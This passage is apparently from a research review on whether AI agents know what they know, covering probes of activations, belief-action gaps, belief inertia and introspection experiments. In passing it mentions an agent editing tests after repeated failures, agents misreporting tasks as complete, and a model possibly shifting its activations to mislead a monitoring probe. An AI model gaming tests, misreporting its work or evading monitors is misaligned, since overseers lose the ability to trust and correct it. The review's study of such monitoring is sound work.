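(change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (100% − change rate in the control).

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 52% in the game, it scores (52 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.4. A model that always anticipated its answer would score 1. Even the best models scored only about 0.5.

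A model might also change more answers without anticipating its original ones, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman tested each explanation. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong, and noise would spread its probabilities more evenly. A model that anticipates its first choice should often switch to its second choice.

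Of the twelve models in this comparison, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers on both question sets in a way that none of these explanations could account for. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiments, reports that when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it switched to its second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% of the time on factual ones. Picking at random among the other three options would give 33%.

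The models changed their answers more often on questions where they had been uncertain the first time. Ackerman points out that a person who could simulate their own answer should have the most trouble with these questions, and suggests that the models do something different from human simulation.

The test also covers only short answers to isolated questions. It is harder for an agent to predict what it would do if the tests kept failing, because its choice may come after 30 tool calls whose results it can't foresee. An agent might correctly predict that it would stop and ask for help after one failed test, but still edit the tests after the tenth failure.

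## Do an agent's answers match what its activations encode about the task?

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact, or because it worked the fact out but failed to report it. Researchers can't tell which by comparing the answer with the environment or the transcript, so they also look at the model's activations.

Most developers of leading models don't give outsiders access to activations, so the evidence comes mainly from fairly small open models, usually in games, where the true state is always known.

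### How a probe is trained

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations encode that an agent is carrying a key. They run the agent through many situations and record the activations at the same point each time, such as the end of the prompt. Each recording is a list of thousands of numbers, and they label it "key" or "no key" according to whether the agent actually has the key. Without changing the model, they train a small classifier, called a probe, on most of the recordings and test it on the rest.

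The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number x by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + k,

where k is a constant. If z is above zero, the probe predicts "key".

High accuracy on new recordings means that the fact can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

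The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct result of a calculation more than 90% of the time, apparently even when the model's own answer was wrong. Perhaps the model had the right result and failed to write it. But the activations also encode the numbers in the question, so a probe might learn to do the calculation from its training examples.

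One way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model encodes is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does well on those too, it is powerful enough to have learned the real labels without much help from the model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this test and explains why many researchers prefer linear probes, which can compute less on their own.

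### Asking about a grid

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed an agent's activations and also asked the agent questions. The agent runs on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and moves through a 9 × 9 grid, where it must pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it sees the whole grid drawn in text and is told whether it has the key, but it gets no record of earlier steps. It reasons in writing and then moves left, right, up or down.

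They recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. One set of probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and another read them at the end of the reasoning, just before the move. These are the results for states that the probes hadn't seen in training:

| What the probe had to identify | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
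| Whether the door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

A random guess at the exact position would be right 2.6% of the time. The prompt already states whether the agent has the key and shows whether the door is open, so the perfect scores establish only that this information reaches the point where the probe reads it.

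The agent may still be keeping track of the grid despite the lower scores after reasoning. The picture is still in its context, and by then the activations may mostly concern the next move. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same model and similar grids, supports this. After reasoning, the accuracy of a probe for the contents of the grid fell from 75% to 60%, while that of a probe for the agent's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

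Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly about its surroundings, such as whether the cell to its left is a wall. On 33 states from a set of failures, it was right about neighbouring walls 93.9% of the time, about doors 99.2% and about the goal 100%, but about keys only 67.4%. When they took the most common of ten sampled answers to each question, accuracy was at least 97% for all four.

The paper's only direct comparison of answers with probes covers whether each of the four neighbouring cells is blocked in 15 states. The model's answers were right all 60 times, while the probes were right 51 times before reasoning and 53 times after it. The paper makes no such comparison for the key, the door or the agent's position.

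The answers do not necessarily reveal the model's activations better than the probes do, because the model answers in a separate forward pass, on a new prompt that ends in a question about that cell. The question may lead it to examine a cell that it never examined when it chose its move. A correct answer shows that the model can find the fact when asked, but not that it had already found it when it chose its move. Similarly, an agent asked whether any copies failed may notice an error message in its context only because of the question.

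### When the probe does better than the answer

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open models in games with hidden information, and the comparison gave the opposite result. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B, and their points depend on both choices. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. The other games were a form of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the word and the others don't know who that player is.

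Sobotka and colleagues asked the models about five hidden facts and also tried to read those facts from the models' activations. Trained probes did better than the models' answers on four of the five. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they used a cruder method than a trained probe.

To test whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, they also trained the same kind of linear predictor on the visible history of the game instead of the activations. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe at predicting how often the opponent picks A, which takes little more than counting. But it stayed near chance on facts that require a more complicated calculation, such as which of two types of opponent the model was facing. For those facts, the activations seem to contain something the model has already worked out.

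Still, some of the probes' lead may come from better calibration, because the probes were trained on labelled games while the models answered without such feedback. If a model always guesses too high, a probe can learn to correct for that error, which remains in the model's answers.

The two studies may differ because the games require the model to infer the answer from many rounds of play, while in the grid it can read the answer off the picture once it knows what to look for.

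### Measuring how far an action departs from a belief

An agent can also have the right information and act against it. To measure this, Okcu and colleagues need two things: what the agent believes and what it wants. The probes supply the belief as a probability q(s) for each possible state s of the grid. They estimate what the agent wants from its past moves, by fitting a function g(s) that gives higher values to states the agent seems to prefer. The expected value of a move a is then

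V(a) = Σ q(s) × g(T(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all possible states and T(s, a) is the next state, as before. The belief-action gap is

R = highest V of any move − V of the move the agent made.

In a constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95. The gap is 1.48. If the agent had known its exact position before choosing, it could have had an expected value of 5.34. The difference of 1.39 between 5.34 and 3.95 is due to not knowing the position and doesn't count towards the gap.

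The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. On the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right at both points, the averages were 0.514 and 0.288, so incorrectly decoded states can't fully explain the gap.

An incorrect estimate of the agent's goals could explain more of it. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of new moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The values before and after reasoning also come from separate fits, so their averages may not be on quite the same scale.

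The gap measures how much value a move gives up. To measure how often moves fail to fit the belief, Arghal and colleagues used a probe to decode a map from the activations at each step and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were among the best on the decoded map, and the other 17.5% didn't fit.

Some of these misfits are probably errors in the decoded map, because the moves fitted the real grid slightly better (86.9%, averaged over the five grid sizes). But 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so the agent may have been making sensible moves from an imprecise picture of the grid. Some of those moves would fit the map by coincidence, though, because more than one direction often leads towards the goal.

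Okcu and colleagues also found three cases where a blurred picture of the grid is a less likely explanation. In each, the agent tried to walk into a wall, but the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately about the same grid. Three hand-picked failures don't show how common this mismatch is, and the question may have drawn the model's attention to the wall.

Another experiment tracked how the agent's preferred move changes while it reasons, by interrupting the reasoning at many points, forcing the model to choose a move, and asking it six questions about the surrounding walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases, the model switched from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. In those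 66 cases, the mistake may have concerned something the questions didn't cover, such as the route to the goal.

In the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the models would have earned more by acting on the beliefs that a probe decoded from their activations. In the repeated game with two choices, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The models' preference for the letter A was part of the problem. They often chose the best action with over 90% probability when it was labeled A, but much less reliably when it was labeled B.

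The prompt told the models to reply with only a letter, so these results may not carry over to agents that reason in writing first. The gap was also smaller in newer models, which were tested using their stated beliefs instead of probes. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared with two possible actions but came back with three.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether a decoded fact affects behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor indicator of how much the model's behaviour depended on it.

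A probe can also recover little from activations that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in images. In the middle layers, altering the parts of the activations that represent the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but altering them no longer affected the answer.

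Attempts to steer agents by changing their activations have had weak effects. Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief about the opponent. In the repeated game, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make against such an opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss-20b was close to chance.

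Okcu and colleagues compared edits to the activations with edits to the written reasoning:

| What they changed | How often the model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Added a direction associated with that move to the activations | 3.6% |
| Added a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replaced the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision | 20.8% |
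| Added a sentence stating that the move was correct | 62.5% to 100%, depending on how sure the model was of its current choice |

The added sentence had much more influence than the edits to the activations, but it named a move outright, so it doesn't show that a corrected fact about the grid would have had the same effect. The edits also targeted activations from which a probe could read how decided the model was, not where the agent was standing. Okcu and colleagues caution that the failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the information there. The model may store it in several places, in which case changing only one would do little.

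### Beliefs that survive contrary observations

Researchers can sometimes recover information missing from a model's answer without reading its activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked a model whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right in exactly half the cases. But its preference for "yes" over "no" tended to be stronger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this preference separated valid from invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where 1 would be perfect.

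In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) used this kind of measurement to study agents that overlook what they have just observed. In one ALFWorld example, the agent sees a knife on a table and then reasons that it still needs to find a knife.

They call their method probing, but it doesn't read the activations. They append a yes-or-no question to the agent's history and compare the probabilities of the two answers. They then ask the same question without the history, to find out which way its wording alone pushes the model. In terms of probabilities, the measurement is

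β = ln[P(yes | history) / P(no | history)] − ln[P(yes | no history) / P(no | no history)]

A = y × β,

where y is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. They count the belief as correct if A is above zero.

Here is an invented example. There is a knife on the table, and the question is "Is there a knife on the table?" With the history, the model gives "yes" a probability of 20% and "no" 80%, so the first term is ln(0.25) = −1.39. Without the history, it gives "yes" 10% and "no" 90%, so the second term is −2.20. The result is

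A = 1 × (−1.39 + 2.20) = 0.81.

The belief counts as correct, even though the model would still answer "no". A positive score therefore means the history has moved the model towards the correct answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The formula may also subtract more than the effect of the wording, because it removes any reasonable expectation about where people keep knives that the model has without the history.

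Wang, Leong and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored its latest observation in its reasoning. For each case, they asked about the overlooked fact at three moments. The average score was near zero before the agent acted, and clearly negative after it acted but before the game replied. The score rose only slightly after the reply, which contained the correct information, and stayed negative. The agents had apparently formed an expectation when they acted and kept it despite the evidence, which Wang, Leong and colleagues call belief inertia.

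The negative score at the end was to be expected, because the cases were chosen for having a next thought that contradicted the observation. In a separate check, the answers to such questions usually agreed with the agent's next thought (96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes"). The timing is more informative because it shows that the agent held the wrong belief before the game replied.

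A long history doesn't seem to be the cause of belief inertia, since 95% of the cases still showed it when the history was cut to the last two turns.

They also added a correct description of the environment to the history. The scores became positive, and the agents completed more tasks. This fits the idea that the wrong beliefs caused the failures, but the description may also have contained other useful facts.

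### Making the agent compare expectation and observation

Wang, Leong and colleagues propose a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update. Before each action, the agent writes what it expected its last action to do, compares this with what it observed, and rewrites a short description of the current state. This description replaces the detailed history.

Tests of the procedure used ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and VirtualHome, another household simulation. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose by about 3 percentage points on average with a changed prompt. For small Qwen models trained to follow the procedure, it rose by about 10 points. The best of these models went from 70.8% to 79.1% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks.

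Part of the improvement could come from the extra writing or the shorter context. To test the effect of extra writing, they had another agent reflect several times before acting. It used slightly more reasoning tokens than their method but completed 46.3% of tasks, compared with 49.8%. If this was the usual test set of 134 unfamiliar tasks, the difference is about five tasks. Their method also beat a system that only summarizes the history by 3.8 points on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 5.9 on unfamiliar ones.

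The agent writes its "estimate" when the observation is already in the prompt, so the estimate isn't a real forecast. The agent could adjust it to fit what it has just read. It couldn't do this if it had to write its expectation before acting, as in the tests of consequence queries.

The procedure also made the belief scores positive in the 100 difficult cases. But by then the agent had written its updated description into the context, where the model could read the answer. The higher scores show that the description was usually right about the overlooked fact, but not what the model would have believed without writing it.

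### How to interpret a mismatch

When researchers have a probe, an answer and an action that all concern the same fact, they can compare each of them with the environment. The possible results suggest different problems:

| Probe | Answer | Action | What this suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Fits the fact | The agent knows the fact and may be using it | The action depends on something else |
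| Right | Right | Doesn't fit | Unused knowledge | The model worked out the answer only when asked, or it is wrong about the action's effects |
| Right | Wrong | Either | Misreport | The probe worked out the fact itself |
| Wrong | Right | Either | Flawed probe | The model looked up the fact only when asked |
| Wrong | Wrong | Usually doesn't fit | Ignorance, or a false belief | The fact is encoded in a form that the probe can't read, and the answer is a misreport |

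The three attempts to walk into a wall look like cases where the model didn't use what it knew, although the evidence that it knew comes from its own answers. The answers about hidden facts in the games often look like misreports, and the result of comparing blocked cells looks like the product of a flawed probe. For each case, the last column gives an explanation that the experiments don't fully rule out.

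A misreport may come from a bias towards "yes", as in the test with the logical conclusions. If so, correcting for that bias would be enough.

The probe's confidence can also help explain why an answer is wrong. If the probe is unsure, the model probably lacks the fact and is making something up, which *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) calls confabulation. If the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong, a misreport is more likely. The same study found that probes and answers can each do better on different questions, and that combining them improved accuracy in four of six tests.

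Belief inertia can't yet be placed in the table, because Wang, Leong and colleagues measured only answers. The activations may have encoded that the knife was on the table even though the answer didn't reflect it. Similarly, when models kept reporting a task as completed, their activations may have encoded that a step remained.

Once the file-copying agent's summary had dropped the two error messages, no probe could have detected those failures from its activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that a deterministic model's complete input determines its activations, so they would contain no information about the two failures.

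If the messages are still in the context, the harness could use a probe to flag likely failed copies and make the agent check the folder before it deletes anything. The probe only has to be right often enough to justify the extra checks, whether or not the model uses the information.

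## Can a language model observe its own processing?

A probe reads a model's activations from outside, but an operator who asks an agent "Did you mean to delete that file?" hopes the model can report on them itself. The agent will usually answer fluently, but this is little evidence that it can observe its own activations, because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts.

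### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria that a model's description of its internal state has to meet to count as introspective:

| Criterion | What it requires | A description that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the sum is near 92, then describes steps it didn't use |
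| Grounding | The description depends on the state and would change if the state changed | A model correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model, but only because training taught it the phrase |
| Internality | The state doesn't influence the description through text the model has already written | A model works out that someone has got round its safety training by reading its own odd replies |
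| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it describes it | Someone stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word |

The arithmetic example comes from an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*.

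The strict meaning of "introspection" used so far requires only accuracy, grounding and internality. Metacognitive representation is an additional requirement. In the "love" example, the model's sentence is true and depends on the internal state without going through earlier text. But the model need not have represented "I am having a thought about love" before producing the word.

Lindsey doesn't demonstrate such a representation directly. In the main experiment, he asks the model whether it detects an inserted thought, rather than what it is thinking about. A tendency to write "love" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes", so the model has to do some further processing.

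### How concept injection works

To test grounding, a researcher has to change the model's internal state without changing its text. Concept injection does this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations as it runs.

The researcher first has to find the pattern. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread.", recorded the activations at one layer just before the answer, and subtracted the average for the same request with other words:

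v = h(bread) − average of h(other words).

The model then received a prompt explaining that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, followed by a question about whether it detected one. While it processed the question and wrote its answer, software changed the activations at the same layer from h to

h′ = h + α × v,

where α is the strength of the injection. In control trials, the software added nothing. The prompt was the same in both cases, so the model couldn't tell from it which kind of trial it was in.

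Another language model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases where the model learns about the injection by reading its own output. In one such case, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then corrected itself.

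### Detection rates and false alarms

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the Claude models in public use reported an injected thought in 100 control trials.

A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore much stronger evidence than a "no". In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, it would correctly say "yes" about 20 times, but about 80 of its 180 "no" answers would be wrong. Even a "yes" is convincing only when injections are common, because the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3% despite there being no false alarms in 100 trials. At that rate, if only one conversation in 100 contained an injection, about 6% of the "yes" answers would be right.

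Success also depended on the layer and strength of the injection. It was highest for injections about two thirds of the way through the model. Injections at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without recognizing that anything was unusual. The model usually reported nothing when the injection was too weak, and the concept dominated its answer when the injection was too strong. After a strong injection of "dust", for instance, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. The model detected abstract nouns such as "justice" most easily.

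Lindsey tested whether an injection just makes the model more likely to say "yes" by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". The number of "yes" answers didn't rise. The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the concept, but it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

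The result depends much more on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the concept as part of its own processing. The result also depends on training. Models that had been trained only to continue text, and not yet as assistants, reported injected concepts no more often than they gave false alarms when nothing had been injected.

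### Did the model mean to write that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to something an agent might need, which is to recognize actions in its history that it didn't generate. Such actions can appear because developers can write text under the model's name. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

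The models could have recognized that the forced reply "bread" was unintentional by rereading the sentence and judging the word an unlikely reply. To test this, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations for the sentence, before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intentional more often, and in some cases invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, didn't have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on activations from before the word appeared, where it normally prepares what it will write.

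This is some evidence that a model can tell its own output from inserted text by comparing the text with what it was about to write. The same experiment shows how to fool this check. The most effective layer differed from the one in the main experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. An agent could use this check only on turns still in its context, because compaction removes the text from which the model computes the activations it would check.

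### Gate heads and router heads

Lindsey's experiments do not show how an altered activation becomes a report. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced this process in three small open models. They listed ten words in the prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the answer from text it had already written, and nobody had to interpret a free-form reply.

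Averaged over six ways of labelling the ten words, Qwen3-4B found the right word in 54% of the trials with an injection, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the words. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of trials, respectively. The results depended heavily on the labels. With digits in shuffled order, for example, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

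These scores aren't comparable with the 20% for Opus 4.1. The models only had to locate the injection, not name the concept, and Zou and colleagues had searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that each model located best. The injections were also three to six times as large as the original activations.

They then looked for which of the models' attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in the text to another, were responsible. In the middle layers, they found groups of 32 "gate heads", at most about 4% of each model's total heads, that influence whether the model reports an injection. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" help determine which position it reports.

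To test the gate heads, Zou and colleagues replaced their outputs in one run with the outputs from another run on the same text:

| What happened in the run | Answer counted | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injection, but gate heads set to their normal outputs | "none" | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| No injection | any position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
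| No injection, but gate heads set to outputs from a run with one | any position | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

Changing the gate heads could suppress a correct report or produce a false one. A test of the router heads combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position matching the router heads' outputs in 38–40% of trials and the position matching the gate heads' outputs in only 3–5%.

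With the gate heads set to normal, the models answered "none" in 54–76% of trials even when the router heads carried the position of an injection. The position was represented inside the model but usually didn't reach the answer. An agent could fail to report an error for a similar reason, although nobody has looked for such a gate in an agent.

How strongly the gate heads respond also helps explain why the models miss some concepts. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. For the well-located concepts, the changes that reached the gate heads were only slightly larger, but these changes matched what the heads respond to much more closely. A large internal change can therefore go unreported if the heads aren't sensitive to it.

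### Reporting and controlling chosen directions

An injection puts the model into a state it would never reach in ordinary use. Ji-An and colleagues instead tested whether models can report on the activations a normal sentence produces. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

They first chose a direction in the space of activations. A sentence's score along this direction is a weighted sum of its average activations, as in a linear probe. They labelled high-scoring sentences 1 and low-scoring sentences 0. The prompt contained up to a few hundred labelled sentences, each describing something moral or immoral that the speaker had done. The model had to predict the label of a new sentence without being told what the labels meant.

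Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples, but it never came close to what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. It did best with the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. Among other directions, it did better with those along which the activations vary most. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their own activity.

The experimenters also asked models to control their activations by imitating one of the labels. In one version, the model wrote its own sentence. In the other, the experimenters supplied the sentence, so the model could change only how it processed the words. Activations shifted in the requested direction in both versions, but much less with a supplied sentence. Larger models generally had more control. If a harness uses a probe to monitor an agent, a model that can shift its activations might be able to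 mislead the probe.

However, a model may be able to predict the labels from the sentences alone, without observing its activations. For example, the sentences with label 1 may be about kindness and those with label 0 about cruelty. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this explanation by training simple classifiers on the representations of the words before the model's layers had processed them. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They also tested it with a direction built from randomly shuffled moral labels, which no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

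The shuffled labels don't prove that a model has no access, because it might have access to meaningful directions but not to arbitrary ones. Together, though, the two tests remove the reason for thinking it has access.

The control results have a similar problem. A model that takes label 1 to mean "moral" can write a moral sentence, and the sentence's content will produce the matching activations. This can't explain the results when the experimenters supply the sentence, but the instruction itself may then change how the model processes the words. Lindsey found a related effect by asking models to write an unrelated sentence while "thinking about" aquariums. Their activations resembled the pattern for aquariums more closely than when they were told not to think about aquariums. Lindsey notes that this may not require introspection, in which case it would be what Nelson and Narens call control,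 without monitoring.

### Could another model do just as well?

Much of the dispute is about whether a model has privileged access, meaning that it can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same text could not.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which gives a direct measure of its preferences. Given a pair such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", the model's preference for the first sentence is

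D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

One can also ask the model which sentence is better and compare the probabilities of its two possible answers:

M = log P("1") − log P("2").

If the model answers by consulting its own preferences, M should follow the model's own D more closely than any other model's D. But two models with similar training will have similar preferences anyway, so the fair comparison is with a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

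Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 294 pairs of sentences. The models did well both when answering questions about the sentences and when assigning them probabilities, but their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities. More importantly, a model's answers matched the probabilities of very similar models about as well as they matched its own, so they showed no privileged access to its own probabilities. They found no privileged access in a test of word prediction either.

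Their results concern what a model has learned about language, not what it is processing at a given moment, so they don't contradict the injection experiments. They do weaken the argument from self-prediction. Binder and colleagues found that trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, but those other models were not near twins. *Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026), however, reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would behave, although their performance doesn't transfer easily between tasks. Even if this is right, knowing how one would behave is different from observing one's current state.

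Some researchers don't require privileged access for introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. They apply this definition to a model that infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each next word. A high temperature makes the model's text erratic, and the model can read that text and conclude that the temperature is high. The setting is therefore causally linked to the report.

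In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues object to the weaker standard because a person reading the same text could reach the same conclusion. They would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. The weaker standard would cover an agent that reads its own transcript and reports that it has copied 25 files, although anyone else with the transcript could do this equally well.

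Concept injection meets the stricter standard in one respect. An outsider who sees only the prompt cannot tell whether the software has altered the activations, but Opus 4.1 sometimes reports the alteration before its own text shows any sign of it. Singh and colleagues accept that the design requires privileged access, but they object to the experiment on other grounds.

### Does noticing a change require a view of oneself?

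Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation, in which the system represents something about its own representations. Good performance alone can't show that a system does this, because a much simpler detector could produce the same answers. For example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would detect many injections, and its reports would be accurate and grounded. But hardly anyone would say that the program observes its own thoughts.

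Every answer a language model gives depends on its activations. When a model labels a film review as positive, it uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on that representation.

Lindsey's trials contained either an injection or nothing unusual, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" would be true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left the activations alone. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models seem to have been detecting something unusual in general, rather than injections specifically.

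Claude might do better, but Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the models Lindsey used. Lindsey showed that Claude models can copy out a sentence and also name a concept injected while they read it, so an injection doesn't simply replace what the model reads. However, the models didn't have to judge whether the concept came from the text or from an intervention, which is the distinction the open models failed to make.

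Zou and colleagues offer evidence that the three models weren't reacting only to the size of an injection. When they injected random patterns of the same size in place of concepts, the models named a position no more often than when there was no injection. When they replaced a word in the prompt without injecting anything, the models found the change in at most about 11% of trials, so an out-of-place word doesn't explain the result either.

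The comparison with random patterns isn't quite fair, because Zou and colleagues selected the concepts that the models located best but didn't select among the random patterns. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 reacted to random patterns in nine of 100 trials, although these had to be about four times as strong as the usual injections. Zou and colleagues also accept that a model can detect changes even if it reacts only to certain kinds. In their view, noticing an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the anomaly, doesn't go through the model's own text, and involves more than putting the change straight into words.

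They argue that the gate heads support this last point, because a model can encode an injection's position without reporting it. Something between the injection and the answer must control the report. This shows that reporting takes more than one step, but not that any step represents the model's own state as its own. A burglar alarm with a separate switch for its siren also reports in more than one step, and it has no representation of itself. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a self-monitoring process that researchers can separate from the ordinary processing it monitors, and the gate heads are at most a candidate for part of such a process.

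### Do the report and the behaviour have the same cause?

Another approach is to leave aside how the model represents itself and ask whether its report and its behaviour come from the same place. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, for example, might choose between washing machines that differ in price, noise and three other respects. Each character's preferences follow a formula with random weights:

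U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each x is a feature of the product, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each p is how much the character cares about it. The model learned only from correct choices and never saw the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense couldn't reveal them.

Atkinson and colleagues then asked the model, in a separate context, how heavily it had weighted each feature, and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. Nobody had trained the model to report anything. After 1,000 steps of training, Qwen3-32B's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen slightly, to 0.92, and the second had risen sharply, to 0.83.

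Over the same period, the learned preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences had to be in early enough layers for the mechanisms that put information into words to use them. A further experiment fits this idea. Qwen3-14B couldn't report its preferences accurately when training could change all 40 of its layers, but did markedly better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

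They then tried to identify which models reported accurately without checking their reports. They trained small sets of additional weights on new characters, half on top of the 1,000-step model and half on top of the 3,000-step model. For each set, they estimated how much each part of the new weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the 32 accurate models and 0.08 for the 32 inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, it also took 8 to 12 times fewer of the parts that mattered most for one task to account for a given share of the effect on the other than it did in the inaccurate models.

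This method can test grounding when nobody knows the correct answer, which is when an operator would most want a trustworthy report. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't yet classify an individual model. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some of the difference in similarity may come from other changes during those 2,000 steps.

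The findings concern preferences stored in a model's weights through long training. An agent's belief that it has copied 25 files forms during a single task, so the test would need to be adapted to information in the context.

### How far this reaches for agents

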